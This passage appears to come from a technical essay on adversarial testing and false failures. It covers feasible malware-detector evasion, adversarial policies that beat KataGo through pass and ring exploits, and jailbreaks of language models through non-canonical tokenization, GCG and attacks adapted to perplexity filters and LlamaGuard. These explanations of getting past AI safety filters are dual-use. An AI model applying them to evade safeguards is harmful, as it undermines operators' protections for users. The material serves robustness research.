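where z′ is the changed program and η stands for the side effects. These may move the program further from detection or back towards it, and testers generally can't calculate which in advance. The problem remains open. *Tarallo* (2025) and *REPLICANT* (2026), two recent papers on evading malware detectors, both start from it, and *Evaluating the robustness of adversarial defenses in malware detection systems* (2025) uses an approximate route back from vectors to programs.

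Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a real program can evade a classifier only if an attack in feature space exists, because any program that evades the classifier has a feature vector that evades it. A proof that no feature-space attack exists therefore also rules out attacks with real programs. But an evasive vector guarantees an evasive program only if the attacker knows how to make any permitted feature change in a real program without side effects.

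### Four constraints on a real attack

Pierazzi and colleagues list four things that someone who designs an attack on real objects has to specify:

- **Available transformations:** which changes the attacker can make. An attacker might be able to add code to a program but not safely remove any.
- **Preserved semantics:** what has to stay the same. Malware that no longer does its damage is useless to the attacker.
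- **Plausibility:** what the result must look like to a person who inspects it.
- **Robustness to preprocessing:** which automatic clean-up the change must survive, such as the removal of code that never runs or the compression of an image.

Only some items in this list concern reachability. Anyone can submit a broken or harmless file to a malware detector, so a change that destroys the program's function may still produce a reachable input. But if the detector labels that file harmless, the label is correct. Requiring preserved semantics keeps such correct answers out of F, as label preservation does for images. Preprocessing does affect R, as a chatbot's filters do. Plausibility matters if an analyst looks at the file afterwards, but may not matter in a fully automatic system.

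The researchers used the list to criticise earlier attacks. One attack added unused permissions to an app's declarations, which a simple check could find and remove. Another inserted calls that did nothing, which a defender could filter out. Both could succeed against a classifier on its own but fail against a product that cleans its inputs first.

### The Android experiment

To show that all four constraints can hold at once, Pierazzi and colleagues attacked DREBIN, an Android malware detector that checks whether an app has features such as permissions and web addresses. They collected about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018, of which 17,625 were malicious, and trained the detector on two thirds of them. They also trained Sec-SVM, a hardened version that spreads its decision over more features so that an attacker has to change more of them. The remaining third contained 5,952 malicious apps.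 Before any attack, DREBIN caught 5,330 of these (90%) and Sec-SVM caught 4,108 (69%). The researchers attacked each detector using only the malicious apps it had caught.

The attack copies pieces of code from harmless apps into a malicious one, where they never run. The search picks pieces whose features the detector associates with harmless apps, and it accounts for the other features those pieces add. The attack only adds code, so the malicious part should work as before. Taking each piece from a real app makes the result more plausible, and the researchers made it hard for automatic analysis to detect that the added code never runs. They generously assumed that the attacker knows everything about the detector, but the final input is an ordinary app file that anybody could submit.

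Every app that the researchers built evaded the detector. This 100% success rate excludes attempts in which their code-editing tool crashed, which they attribute to bugs in the tool and not to limits of the attack. They completed between 73.3% and 89.5% of attempts, depending on the detector and on the level of confidence they wanted in its misclassification. Changing an app took less than 100 seconds in most cases. They installed and started the changed apps on a simulated phone, but describe this as only a basic check. They inferred from the attack's design that the malicious functions still worked.

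Feature-space tests can include changes that nobody could make to a real program. The result for Sec-SVM shows that they can also miss feasible attacks if they limit the number of changed features. Sec-SVM's developers measured safety by how many features an attacker must change, and by that measure it was stronger than DREBIN. But the number matters little in a real app, because one transplanted piece of code can bring many features with it. Pierazzi and colleagues conclude that the old measure overestimated the defence. Evading Sec-SVM takes more than 50 changed features on average, while an earlier feature-space attack allowed at most 20. Sec-SVM would probably have passed a test with that limit, even though an attacker can make some of the excluded changes in two minutes.

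### Training on attacks that could not happen

Red teams also use failing inputs for repair. In adversarial training, developers generate attacks on a model and train it to answer them correctly. In its standard form, the developers look for model settings θ that solve

min over θ of E [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here L measures the model's error on the changed input x + δ, whose correct label is y. The inner part finds the permitted change that most increases the error on each example, and the outer part adjusts the model to reduce the average of those errors. *REPLICANT* counts this method, adversarial training, among the few defences against evasion that have consistently worked. However, it requires many attacks, and feasible ones take a lot of computation to generate.

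Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, tested whether faster, unrealistic attacks could replace realistic ones. The realistic attacks took between 3.8 and 22,650 times as long per example as the fastest unrealistic attack for the same task. The difference was a fraction of a second for text, but for malware the realistic attack took 45.3 seconds and the unrealistic one 0.002, partly because each altered program had to be run in an isolated environment to check that it still worked.

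They hardened models for three tasks and measured robust accuracy, the share of attacked examples that a model still labels correctly:

- For text, the unrealistic attack, DeepWordBug, swaps characters, as in "pKorly executed comedy". The realistic ones, TextFooler and PWWS, replace words with synonyms.
- For botnet traffic, which comes from networks of hijacked computers, the unrealistic attack is PGD, a standard method that follows the model's gradient (the direction in which its error grows fastest) and ignores how features depend on each other. The realistic attack, FENCE, adjusts related features together, so that a change in the number of packets also changes the number of bytes.
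- For Windows malware, the realistic attack, AIMED, alters the program file itself. The unrealistic attacks are PGD and two versions of a search called MoEvA2, one of which obeys a set of written rules about the features.

The table shows robust accuracy against realistic attacks. In the last column, the text models were trained on TextFooler and the others on the attack named in their row.

| Task and data | Realistic attack | No hardening | Hardened on unrealistic attacks | Hardened on realistic attacks |
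|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text: film reviews | TextFooler | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% |
| Text: film reviews | PWWS | 12.2% | 19.6% | 27.5% |
| Text: offensive tweets | TextFooler | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% |
| Text: offensive tweets | PWWS | 18.5% | 28.0% | 45.0% |
| Text: news | TextFooler | 16.1% | 17.3% | 26.1% |
| Text: news | PWWS | 32.4% | 39.9% | 45.7% |
| Botnet: Neris | FENCE | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnet: Rbot | FENCE | 84.9% | 100% | 100% |
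| Botnet: Virut | FENCE | 70.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Windows malware | AIMED | 76.3% | 75.4–76.8% | 95.2% |

For text, training on misspellings helped a little and training on synonyms helped more. The largest gap between the two was 24 points, for offensive tweets under the TextFooler attack. The paper's summary gives 16.94, which is the largest gap under another attack, PWWS. The best text model still got more than half of the attacked examples wrong. Training on four times as many misspellings brought no further gain.

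The text case is weak evidence about inputs that a system cannot receive, because people often misspell words. Dyrmishi and colleagues call the misspelled examples unrealistic because a spelling checker filtered out 87.4% of them, compared with 7.3% of TextFooler's. A deployed system without a spelling checker can receive both kinds, so for that system the study compares two kinds of feasible input.

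The botnet case is a better test because every PGD example broke at least one known rule for traffic data. Training on these examples still worked as well as training on FENCE examples, and it reduced ordinary performance less. On Virut, a standard score for separating botnet from normal traffic (100 is perfect and 50 is chance) fell from 80.0 without hardening to 78.8 with PGD and 71.9 with FENCE. The perfect robust accuracies need some caution because the researchers attacked only botnet examples, so a detector that flagged everything would also get 100%. The separation score does not measure how often the hardened detectors raise false alarms in normal operation. The paper's closing discussion also gives 99.70% where the results section gives 100%.

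Training the malware detector on unrealistic attacks barely changed its robust accuracy. PGD raised it by 0.6 points, and both versions of MoEvA2 lowered it slightly. Increasing the number of training examples from 1,500 to 6,000 made no difference. The stricter version of MoEvA2 took 36 seconds to generate each example, and all its examples satisfied the written rules, but there was no guarantee that a working program corresponded to each one. The comparison with PGD is slightly unfair because PGD needs a gradient and the malware detector had none, so the researchers had to generate PGD's examples against a separate neural network.

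### Direction and size

Dyrmishi and colleagues explain the different outcomes by comparing the changes that the attacks make. For direction they use cosine similarity, which is 1 when two attacks push an example the same way and 0 when they push at right angles. For size they define what they call aggressiveness:

aggressiveness = D(x, x̂) / D(x, xⁿⁿ)

D is distance, x is the original example and x̂ is the attacked one. xⁿⁿ is the nearest example that belongs to the attacker's target class and that the model labels correctly. A value of 1 means that the attack moved the example as far as that neighbour.

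In the malware case, the unrealistic attacks had a similarity of only 0.39 to AIMED and averaged about 0.02 in size, compared with 42.26 for AIMED, so training prepared the detector for tiny changes in the wrong direction. In the botnet case, the similarity was between 0.88 and 0.97. PGD and FENCE also changed the same feature most, the number of bytes sent from one network port, so a model that learned not to rely on this feature through training against PGD could also resist FENCE.

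This account fits the malware result well, but it does not explain why text did worse than botnets. The text attacks were just as similar in direction (0.89 and 0.92) and nearly equal in size, while the botnet attacks differed in size by a factor of about four on two of the three data sets. The researchers add that the misspelled examples lie close together, while the synonym examples spread over a wider region and so include many cases that the training did not cover. This is plausible, but they introduced this third factor after seeing the results, and three tasks are too few to test it.

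They also offer a practical rule: if unrealistic examples do not help at a small scale, they never will, however many are used. They tried at most four times the original number, so "never" goes beyond their evidence. The rule still suggests a sensible trial, in which a developer hardens a model on a few easily generated unrealistic examples and tests it against some feasible attacks before producing more of either. This reduces the work of producing feasible attacks but does not eliminate it, because the trial itself requires some.

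They proposed, as future work, learning the rules of a domain from real examples and building them into a fast attack. Ben-Tov and colleagues have since done something close to this with *CaFA*, which searches a data set for combinations of values that almost never occur together, treats them as forbidden, and moves each attacked example to a point that breaks none of these rules. In a test on phishing detection, its examples were easier to turn into actual web pages than those of earlier methods.

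Ben-Tov and colleagues also found that such rules protect a model less than earlier research had suggested. Previous researchers had found that attacks rarely succeed when they have to obey the rules, and had inferred that the rules themselves were protective, but much of the apparent protection came from a weak search. With the same kind of rules and a better search, Ben-Tov and colleagues reached a success rate of 87.6%, compared with at most 60% in the earlier work.

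## Go programs beaten by legal moves

Someone who attacks a malware detector can choose the file it receives, but many attackers have less control. A pedestrian, for example, can change what a self-driving car's camera records only by doing something in the street, and can't edit the pixels. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) asked whether such an attacker can still make an AI system fail. An adversarial policy is a way of acting in a shared environment that leads another agent, the victim, into mistakes. The attacker can change what the victim observes only through actions that the environment allows.

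They tried this on pairs of simulated robots. In one game, a runner tries to cross a line and a blocker tries to stop it. Other researchers had already trained the runner by self-play, in which agents learn from games against each other or earlier versions of themselves. Gleave and colleagues kept the runner fixed and trained a new blocker by trial and error. Fixing the victim turns a two-player game into a one-player problem. If the blocker takes action a in state s, the next state follows

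T′(s, a) = T(s, a, v), with v drawn from π(· | s).

T describes the physics of the game, and π is the runner's policy, which gives the probability of each action in each state. The blocker doesn't need to know π, because it can learn from how the runner behaves.

The new blocker lay contorted on the ground without ever standing up, and it won 86% of the games, compared with 47% for a normal blocker. When the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner won 99% of the games, so the blocker had been winning because the runner could see its position. Odd behaviour alone was not enough to win, since blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of the games.

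These robots played worse than people would, so stronger systems might not have the same weakness. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues therefore attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go.

### Which positions KataGo can receive

Go players take turns placing a stone on a grid, usually 19 by 19, or passing. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling all of its liberties, the empty points next to it. Two passes in a row end the game, and the player who controls more of the board wins.

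Because the rules are fixed, R is easy to define. It contains the positions that can arise from legal moves by the opponent and KataGo's own replies. A legal position therefore falls outside R if KataGo would never play into it. Wang and colleagues built one such position by hand. A person can win it with a simple strategy, but KataGo loses it 40% of the time when it plays against itself. They also criticise an attack by other researchers that adds two moves to the board, because the altered record implies that KataGo had just chosen a bad move. An attacker who could choose KataGo's moves could make it resign.

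The researchers' own adversaries had to play whole games, so every position they produced was one that a deployed Go program could receive. The rules of Go also determine which moves are legal and who wins, so nobody had to judge whether an input was valid or an answer harmful. However, the first attack showed that testers still have to agree on how to count the score.

The researchers had much wider access while searching for the attack than an opponent has during a game. They could give KataGo's neural network any position and read its output, although they could not see its weights. They call this gray-box access, and anyone who downloads KataGo can have it.

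### Training an opponent for one victim

KataGo's network gives a probability for each possible next move and estimates who will win. KataGo normally also searches through possible continuations before each move, and the number of visits measures how much it searches. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is superhuman above 128 visits. Without search, it plays like a weak professional.

The adversary was a smaller network that started with random weights and learned by playing against a fixed copy of KataGo. When searching ahead, a Go program usually predicts its opponent's replies with its own network. The adversary also searched ahead, but it took those replies from KataGo's network, which is why the researchers needed gray-box access.

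A random player would lose every game against full-strength KataGo and have trouble learning. So the researchers first trained the adversary against early, weaker versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as it began to win.

### The early pass and the scoring rule

The first successful adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo playing without search. Training the adversary took the equivalent of 20.4 days on one V100 graphics processor, or 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo.

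The adversary takes one corner and scatters weak stones across the rest of the board. KataGo surrounds these stones and could capture most of them if play continued. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5% after its last move, and it passed in 247 of them. The adversary then passed too, which ended the game, and won.

The attacking program won because Wang and colleagues scored the games with a version of the Tromp-Taylor rules. When people play, they agree at the end which stones are dead, meaning beyond rescue, and remove them before counting. A computer can apply the Tromp-Taylor rules without this agreement. Under these rules the attacking program's scattered stones stayed on the board, so KataGo got no points for the empty areas around them.

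Critics called the result an artefact. In the LessWrong discussion *Adversarial policies beat professional level Go AIs*, one commenter pointed out that KataGo would have won the published games under every rule set that people use. In xutw21's Reddit thread with a similar title, the Go expert Kellin Pelrine suspected that the attack targeted the interpretation and implementation of the rules more than the model. According to these critics, KataGo's pass relied on the implicit precondition that dead stones come off the board before the count, and the test violated it. The failure would then be false, like the one with two address books.

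Wang and colleagues replied that this assumption was unjustified, because the network receives the rules as part of its input and had trained on variants of these rules at least as often as on any other set. They had also switched off the options that make KataGo pass earlier to suit human opponents. Tony Wang, the paper's first author, added on LessWrong that KataGo detects the danger when it searches more. A commenter answered that such positions may have been rare in KataGo's training, and that the network doesn't need to detect by itself what a short search would detect. KataGo's creator, David Wu, put the share of training games under these rules at "a few %", rising to perhaps 10 or 20%.

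Both sides accept that the positions were reachable, since the adversary made only legal moves. They disagree about whether the positions belong in F, which depends on the deployment. If a program plays without search and a computer counts the stones literally, the early pass loses real games. The adversary won 15% of games against KataGo at 8 visits, or 88% when it also simulated KataGo's search, but it could not exploit KataGo at 32 visits or more. Most people use KataGo with enough search that the attack fails, so the critics were right about normal use.

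The researchers then patched KataGo so that it could pass only when its remaining legal moves all lay inside territory it could not lose. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched program. But the patch also forced KataGo to move in a seki, a standoff in which whichever player moves first loses stones, so both should pass. Another adversary learned to set up these standoffs, and it beat only the patched version.

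### The cyclic attack

Wang and colleagues repeated the training against the patched KataGo and got an adversary with a different strategy:

1. It places a small group of stones that looks doomed, and KataGo surrounds it. KataGo's surrounding stones join up into a ring.
2. It slowly surrounds the ring from the outside, while KataGo plays elsewhere.
3. It fills the ring's last liberties and captures all of it, which usually decides the game.

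KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture. A person who had played for a few months might have found the move that saves the ring. Wu suspects that information travels around the ring inside the network, and that the network counts the same liberties several times and so overestimates the ring's safety.

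| KataGo version | Visits per move | Games | Won by the cyclic adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patched | No search | 1,048 | 100% |
| Patched | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| Unpatched | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| Unpatched | 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
| Unpatched | 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

The 72% comes from only 50 games, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 84%. More search clearly helps KataGo, but ten million visits take over an hour per move even on a powerful home computer. In five lost positions, KataGo searched for a billion visits and still chose a losing move each time.

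The scoring objection does not apply here, because KataGo loses a large group of stones. Pelrine, who had raised that objection on Reddit, became a co-author of the paper and learned the attack from the adversary's game records. He won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help against the strongest program then available on KGS, an online Go server, and also beat it after giving it nine extra stones at the start. He beat KataGo and a rival program, Leela Zero, at 100,000 visits each. Other people have since used the attack against several leading programs.

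The adversary is a poor player, and a novice on the research team beat it. It wins by exploiting a specific weakness that ordinary play had not revealed. KataGo had been public since 2019 and had played more than 50 million training games against itself, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before. The adversary needed about a million games and 14% of KataGo's training computation to reach its full strength.

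Testers with only an ordinary opponent's access would probably have missed the attack, but once found, it can be used without special access. The adversary trained only on KataGo, yet it also beat two other programs, Leela Zero in 8 of 132 games and ELF OpenGo in 5 of 142.

Rings of this kind are very uncommon in normal games, so the 97% win rate can't be used to estimate θ, the failure rate in operation. Someone who uses KataGo for practice may never see the failure, but a player who knows the attack can produce it in game after game. The researchers probably raised θ by publishing the attack, even though KataGo itself did not change.

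### Defences that stopped only the known attack

From December 2022, Wu started 0.08% of KataGo's training games from positions in which the cyclic attack was under way. The original adversary won none of 400 games at 1,600 visits against a network from May 2023. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against that network, and it won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits, again by capturing a ring. A red team that only repeated the original attack might have concluded that the problem was gone.

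Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, expected Go to favour defenders because the programs are far better than people, an opponent has few legal moves each turn, and the ring is easy to explain to a novice. The team tested Wu's training, which had by then run for longer, and two defences of their own, and trained new adversaries against each.

| Defence | New attack | Victim's visits | Won by the adversary |
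|---|---|---|---|
| Wu's training, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Wu's training, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Wu's training, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring around a very small group | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Long ring | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Long ring | 4,096 | 4% |
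| Different type of network | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The gift attack is the only one in the table that does not use a ring. KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones and then needs to capture one back. Go forbids any move that repeats an earlier whole-board position, which blocks the recapture. The adversary can then revive a dead group. KataGo's mistake is surprising because its network receives an input that marks the moves this rule forbids. Like the early pass, the gift attack works less well when KataGo searches more.

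In February 2024, Wu added positions from the gift attack and the December ring attack to KataGo's training. The May 2024 network still lost most of its games to the larger ring. A person would find the rings about equally easy to defend against, but a network that had learned to handle one shape often failed on the next.

Over the nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training an adversary against the improved KataGo. The final KataGo beat the adversaries from all the earlier rounds, but it did not reliably beat the last one, which was trained with about a quarter as much computation as KataGo. The long ring came from an adversary that had never played the intermediate versions and was trained with less than 5% as much computation. That attack almost stopped working at 4,096 visits, so the nine rounds gave some protection.

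The vulnerable programs probably all used convolutional networks, which process a board by combining information from neighbouring points, and Wu had suggested that this makes it hard to judge large groups. For the last defence, Tseng and colleagues tested this explanation by training a program with a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant points directly. They estimated that it reached the level of the best human players at 32,768 visits. It still lost to the ring attack, so convolutional networks can't be the only cause. The researchers now suspect self-play, because a program that only plays copies of itself may never learn to punish a mistake that both players make.

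"Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?" reports that defending against any fixed attack takes little computation, and suggests that training on a large enough collection of attacks might protect a Go program fully. Finding the attacks takes much more computation. In the nine-round experiment, training the adversaries took 18 times as much as training KataGo to resist them.

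## Token sequences that no typed text can produce

Before a language model processes a user's text, a program called a tokenizer converts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. Testers who run a model on their own computers can skip this step and choose the tokens themselves, including sequences that the tokenizer would not produce from any text.

### One string, several splits

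Most language models split text into tokens with a method called byte-pair encoding. The vocabulary starts with single characters, and the software that builds it repeatedly finds the most frequent pair of adjacent tokens and adds their combination as a new token. Each addition becomes a merge rule. To split a text, the tokenizer starts from single characters and applies the merge rules in the order it learned them.

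This procedure gives one split for each text, even where the vocabulary would allow others. *Adversarial Tokenization* (Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck, 2025) uses the word "tokenization" as an example. Llama 3's tokenizer always splits it into "token" and "ization", although the vocabulary also contains "iza" and "tion", which would allow "token", "iza", "tion". Researchers call the tokenizer's split canonical and all the others non-canonical. The number of possible splits grows exponentially with the length of the text, and a short example in Geh and colleagues' slides has 784.

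Some vocabularies contain individual tokens that no text can produce. Purason, Chizhov and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Old Tokenizers New Words*, describe a tokenizer that splits "information" into "inform" and "ation". If a developer adds "infor" and "mation" to its vocabulary, the tokenizer still applies its older merge rules first, so the new tokens go unused. When the researchers extended the Qwen 2.5 tokenizer this way, with 32,000 tokens for each of 70 languages, merging could never produce 10.5% of the added tokens on average.

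### The round-trip check

Testers can find out whether a token sequence s corresponds to a text by converting it to text and back:

s can come from text if and only if tokenize(decode(s)) = s.

Here "decode" joins the tokens into a string. The check works because decoding a text's tokens always returns that text, so decode(s) is the only text that could have produced s. If the tokenizer splits decode(s) into a different sequence, no text can produce s.

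One quick computation shows whether typed text can produce a given token sequence. This is much easier than showing that a failure was false in Gross and colleagues' Java programs, which meant ruling out every possible sequence of clicks. But the computation covers only the tokenizer, so a sequence that passes may still exceed a length limit or contain something that a filter blocks.

The check also has to use the tokenizer exactly as the product runs it. Purason and colleagues point out that some tokenizers, including Llama 3's, skip the merging when a whole chunk of text matches an entry in the vocabulary. Some tokens can arise only through this shortcut, so a check with the shortcut switched off would wrongly reject them. Land and Bartolo (2024) found in *Fishing for Magikarp* that Google's Gemma models had tokens for certain web-page tags, but that text containing the tags never produced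 those tokens because an earlier step broke the tags up. Google then released a fix that added sequences to R, the set of inputs that can reach the model, without changing the model.

Whether users can produce special tokens, such as the markers that show where a message begins, also depends on the product. A service may make these markers unreachable by removing them from users' messages, but Land and Bartolo found tokenizers that accept them as typed text.

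### Merges across a boundary

Before a chat service passes a conversation to the model, it wraps each message in a chat template, a fixed pattern of text and markers that shows who is speaking. The tokenizer then processes the whole conversation and can merge the end of a message with the template text that follows it.

Suppose the template adds a line break after every user's message, and the vocabulary contains one token for a full stop followed by a line break. A tester finds that a message ending with the full-stop token makes the model fail. The message passes the round-trip check on its own. But in a real conversation, the tokenizer merges the full stop with the line break, so the model receives a different last token from the one the tester used. If the attack depended on the original token, it fails when somebody types it.

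### Why automated attacks search over tokens

A language model calculates how likely an answer is from the tokens in its input. Someone with access to the model's internals can work backward through this calculation to estimate which replacement tokens would make a forbidden answer more likely. Text has to be converted to tokens before these estimates can be made. GCG, a widely used attack from 2023, adds a run of tokens to a harmful request and uses the estimates to improve that run through many small replacements.

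The search picks tokens for their effect on the model and does not favour adjacent tokens that the tokenizer would keep separate. *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* (Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the search finds "abc" followed by "def", but the tokenizer always splits "abcdef" into "abcd" and "ef". The attacker can send the string, but the model won't receive the tokens that the search selected.

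*AdversariaLLM* (2025), which presents a toolbox for testing language models against jailbreaks, measured how often an attack search proposes token sequences that no text can produce. Earlier tools ran the round-trip check only on the added tokens, so they missed merges with the text on either side. The new toolbox checks the whole conversation. In 3,000 runs of GCG, which produced 750,000 candidate prompts, the new check rejected 56.4% of the candidates, compared with 54.7% for an earlier tool.

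The two checks differ by about four candidates in an average run, a difference the paper rounds to 2%. It affected 94% of the runs, and in some, up to 15% of the candidates that earlier checks had accepted were unreachable. These figures count candidates, many of which would have failed anyway, so they don't show how many published successes were false.

### Whether the check weakens the attack

*AdversariaLLM* reports that GCG's success rate on some models was up to 28% higher with its corrections to how tools handle tokens than with standard software, although the models, requests and attack were the same. The gain came even though one of the corrections was a stricter check that rejects many candidates. The others fixed misplaced spaces and wrong end-of-message markers, and the paper doesn't separate their effects, so the check may have contributed little of the gain or even reduced it.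 A likely reason for the overall improvement is that a search run on slightly wrong tokens optimizes an input that the model will never receive.

Hayase and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in an attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a commercial model whose weights OpenAI had not published. They tried to make it output 574 specific harmful strings. OpenAI's API accepted lists of token numbers as well as text, but the researchers converted each candidate to text and back into tokens before submitting it, so that it would also work as a typed prompt. They succeeded for 86.0% of the strings, for at most 20 cents each, and noticed no effect of re-tokenizing on their success rate. They do not give figures for the comparison, so they could have missed a small loss.

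Both results concern attacks that can choose their text freely. When the tokenizer rules out one candidate, the search can usually move on to many others that work about as well. An attack that keeps its text fixed doesn't have these alternatives.

### The same words in different tokens

Geh and colleagues built such an attack. They left every harmful request unchanged and searched for a different split that would make the model more likely to comply. They tried it on small versions of three open models with three collections of harmful requests. An automatic grader scored the answers from 0 (a refusal or a useless answer) to 1 (a full and relevant answer). The table gives the average score for the canonical split and then for the split they found.

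| Model | AdvBench | Malicious | Masterkey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.023 → 0.275 | 0.176 → 0.517 | 0.272 → 0.451 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.020 → 0.150 | 0.042 → 0.104 | 0.219 → 0.290 |
| OLMo 2 | 0.015 → 0.214 | 0.036 → 0.238 | 0.231 → 0.370 |

The attack scored higher on Llama 3 than any other attack tested, but on the other two models, at least one earlier attack scored higher on every collection.

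The attack depends on the model still understanding the request. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that models trained to follow instructions kept up to 93.4% of their usual performance across 20 benchmarks when the researchers split the text at random. Geh and colleagues hypothesize that models learn the meaning of many splits during their main training, while safety training uses much less text and may not carry over to unusual splits. They did not test this by changing the training. The evidence on safety is also limited to English, according to *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026), which found that models' general ability to handle unusual splits varies widely between languages.

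### Who can send an unusual split

Anyone can give these sequences to a model whose weights are public, because they run the tokenizer themselves and can skip it. For those models, these failures can occur in practice, although someone who has the weights can also attack the model by changing its internals. Users can also send these sequences through an API that accepts token numbers, as OpenAI's did when Hayase and colleagues attacked it.

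Users of a text-only service cannot submit these sequences, because the service's own tokenizer splits whatever they type in the canonical way. Geh and colleagues acknowledge that accepting only text blocks their attack, but they object that it removes access some customers need, for instance to adapt a model to their own data, and that it does not protect open models. For a shop's support chatbot, though, the scores in the table describe false failures, which the shop has no reason to fix unless it plans to accept tokens directly.

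The same reasoning applies to a filter placed in front of the model. LlamaGuard, a model that screens messages for harmful content, missed 16.15% of the AdvBench requests when Geh and colleagues altered how the text was split into tokens, compared with 3.27% when the split was canonical. If a service passes the message to the filter as text, the filter's tokenizer restores the canonical split and the increase disappears.

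Even a text-only service may deliver some non-canonical sequences to its model. Geh and colleagues note that models produce them in their own answers. A model generates one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next, so an unusual split early in an answer is part of the input for the rest. An operator may also create them on purpose. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) proposed randomly breaking some of a message's tokens into smaller ones, which might disrupt attacks that rely on a particular combination. Users cannot choose the split directly in either case, so a search for the worst one would still overstate the risk, but tests with random splits would be reasonable.

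Developers who publish their weights can also train their models to handle these sequences. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026) reports that varying how text is split into tokens during training makes models substantially more robust to non-canonical and adversarial splits.

### Limiting tests to likely text

Some researchers want to restrict test inputs further, to text that resembles what people write. Token searches often produce strings that look like gibberish, which can seem unrealistic. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024) defined an exact rule for this restriction in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*. An earlier version was titled "A Realistic Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks".

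Their rule measures how common each pair of neighbouring tokens is in a collection of one trillion tokens of books, web pages, code and other text. The probability of a token w after a token v is

P(w | v) = (number of times w follows v) / (number of times v occurs),

with a small correction so that pairs missing from the collection do not get a probability of zero. For a run of eight tokens, the perplexity is

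( 1/P(w₂ | w₁) × 1/P(w₃ | w₂) × … × 1/P(w₈ | w₇) )^(1/7).

A high perplexity means that the pairs are rare. The rule rejects an input if the perplexity of any eight consecutive tokens reaches 38,276, a limit the researchers chose so that 99.9% of ordinary text would pass. The rest of their threat model resembles ordinary chat use. The attacker sends one message and cannot change the system prompt or the template, or write the beginning of the model's answer, but may inspect the model's internals while searching.

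Unlike the round-trip check, this rule excludes inputs that a deployed system can receive, because the tokenizer processes typed gibberish like any other text. Ordinary users also send unlikely text when they paste error messages, serial numbers or badly scanned documents. Gibberish may be very rare in normal use, but an attacker chooses which messages to send and needs to find only one that works.

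If the operator installs the rule as a filter, it becomes part of the interface and removes those inputs from R. Boreiko and colleagues note that NVIDIA recommends such filters for products. Testers should then attack the model with the filter in place, and the paper shows why they also have to adapt their attacks to it. The researchers ran five attacks on ten models, using 300 harmful requests. GCG and PRS, which both search over tokens, almost never got past the filter in their original form. The researchers then changed each attack to consider only candidates the filter would accept.

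| Attack | Method | Average success without the filter | Average success when adapted to the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRS | Token search within a written template | 89% | 82% |
| GCG | Token search | 28% | 24% |
| AutoDAN | Fluent text | 22% | 19% |
| PAIR | Fluent text | 13% | 13% |
| BEAST | Fluent text | 10% | 10% |

A team that tested only the original versions would have concluded that the filter stopped token searches, while one that left them out as unrealistic would have missed the strongest attack. Hayase and colleagues had expected a perplexity filter to detect their attack but thought that an adapted version might get through. According to Boreiko and colleagues, *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* had already reported low success for adapted attacks in 2023, which created a false sense of security. A weak search had made a restriction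 look protective, as with the phishing rules that Ben-Tov and colleagues examined.

A stricter limit protects better, but it also blocks more ordinary messages. When the researchers lowered the limit so that only 95% of ordinary text would pass, turning away about one message in 20, PRS had trouble exceeding a 25% success rate on one of the Llama 2 models, compared with 63% under the original limit. The 25% figure comes from a smaller test with 50 requests.

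Even the lenient limit rejects many plainly worded requests in some other languages, because the researchers built it from a collection that is officially English only. They translated their 300 harmful but plainly worded requests and counted how many the filter rejected as unlikely. It rejected one request in English (0.3%), 29.0% in German, 37.7% in French and 68.7% in Finnish, but none in Chinese or Korean. Boreiko and colleagues consider these rates relatively low for most of the simpler languages, but an operator with Finnish customers could hardly use the filter. If testers used the same limit to decide which inputs were realistic, they would leave out most plain requests in Finnish, even though any Finnish speaker could type them.

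## Language models tested by changing their internals

Besides feeding a model unusual token sequences, testers who have its weights can alter those weights or the numbers that the model computes on its way to an answer. These tests provide the strongest argument for unconstrained testing, because they can reveal dangerous knowledge that a long search over prompts has missed. However, a failure that appears only after such a change looks like a false failure, because customers of a hosted service normally cannot make either kind of change.

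A prompt search can miss a great deal because there are far more possible 20-token strings than particles in the known universe. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) address this problem with model tampering, which means attacking a model by changing its internals. They borrow the idea from engineers, who design buildings to withstand several times the load they expect.

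### Where testers intervene

A language model first replaces each token with an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents the token. The embeddings then pass through a series of layers. Each layer uses its weights to turn the numbers it receives into new ones, called activations. Testers can intervene at several points:

- In an embedding-space attack, they add small amounts to the embeddings. The result usually matches no token in the vocabulary, so nobody can type it.
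- In an activation attack, they make similar changes to the output of a later layer.
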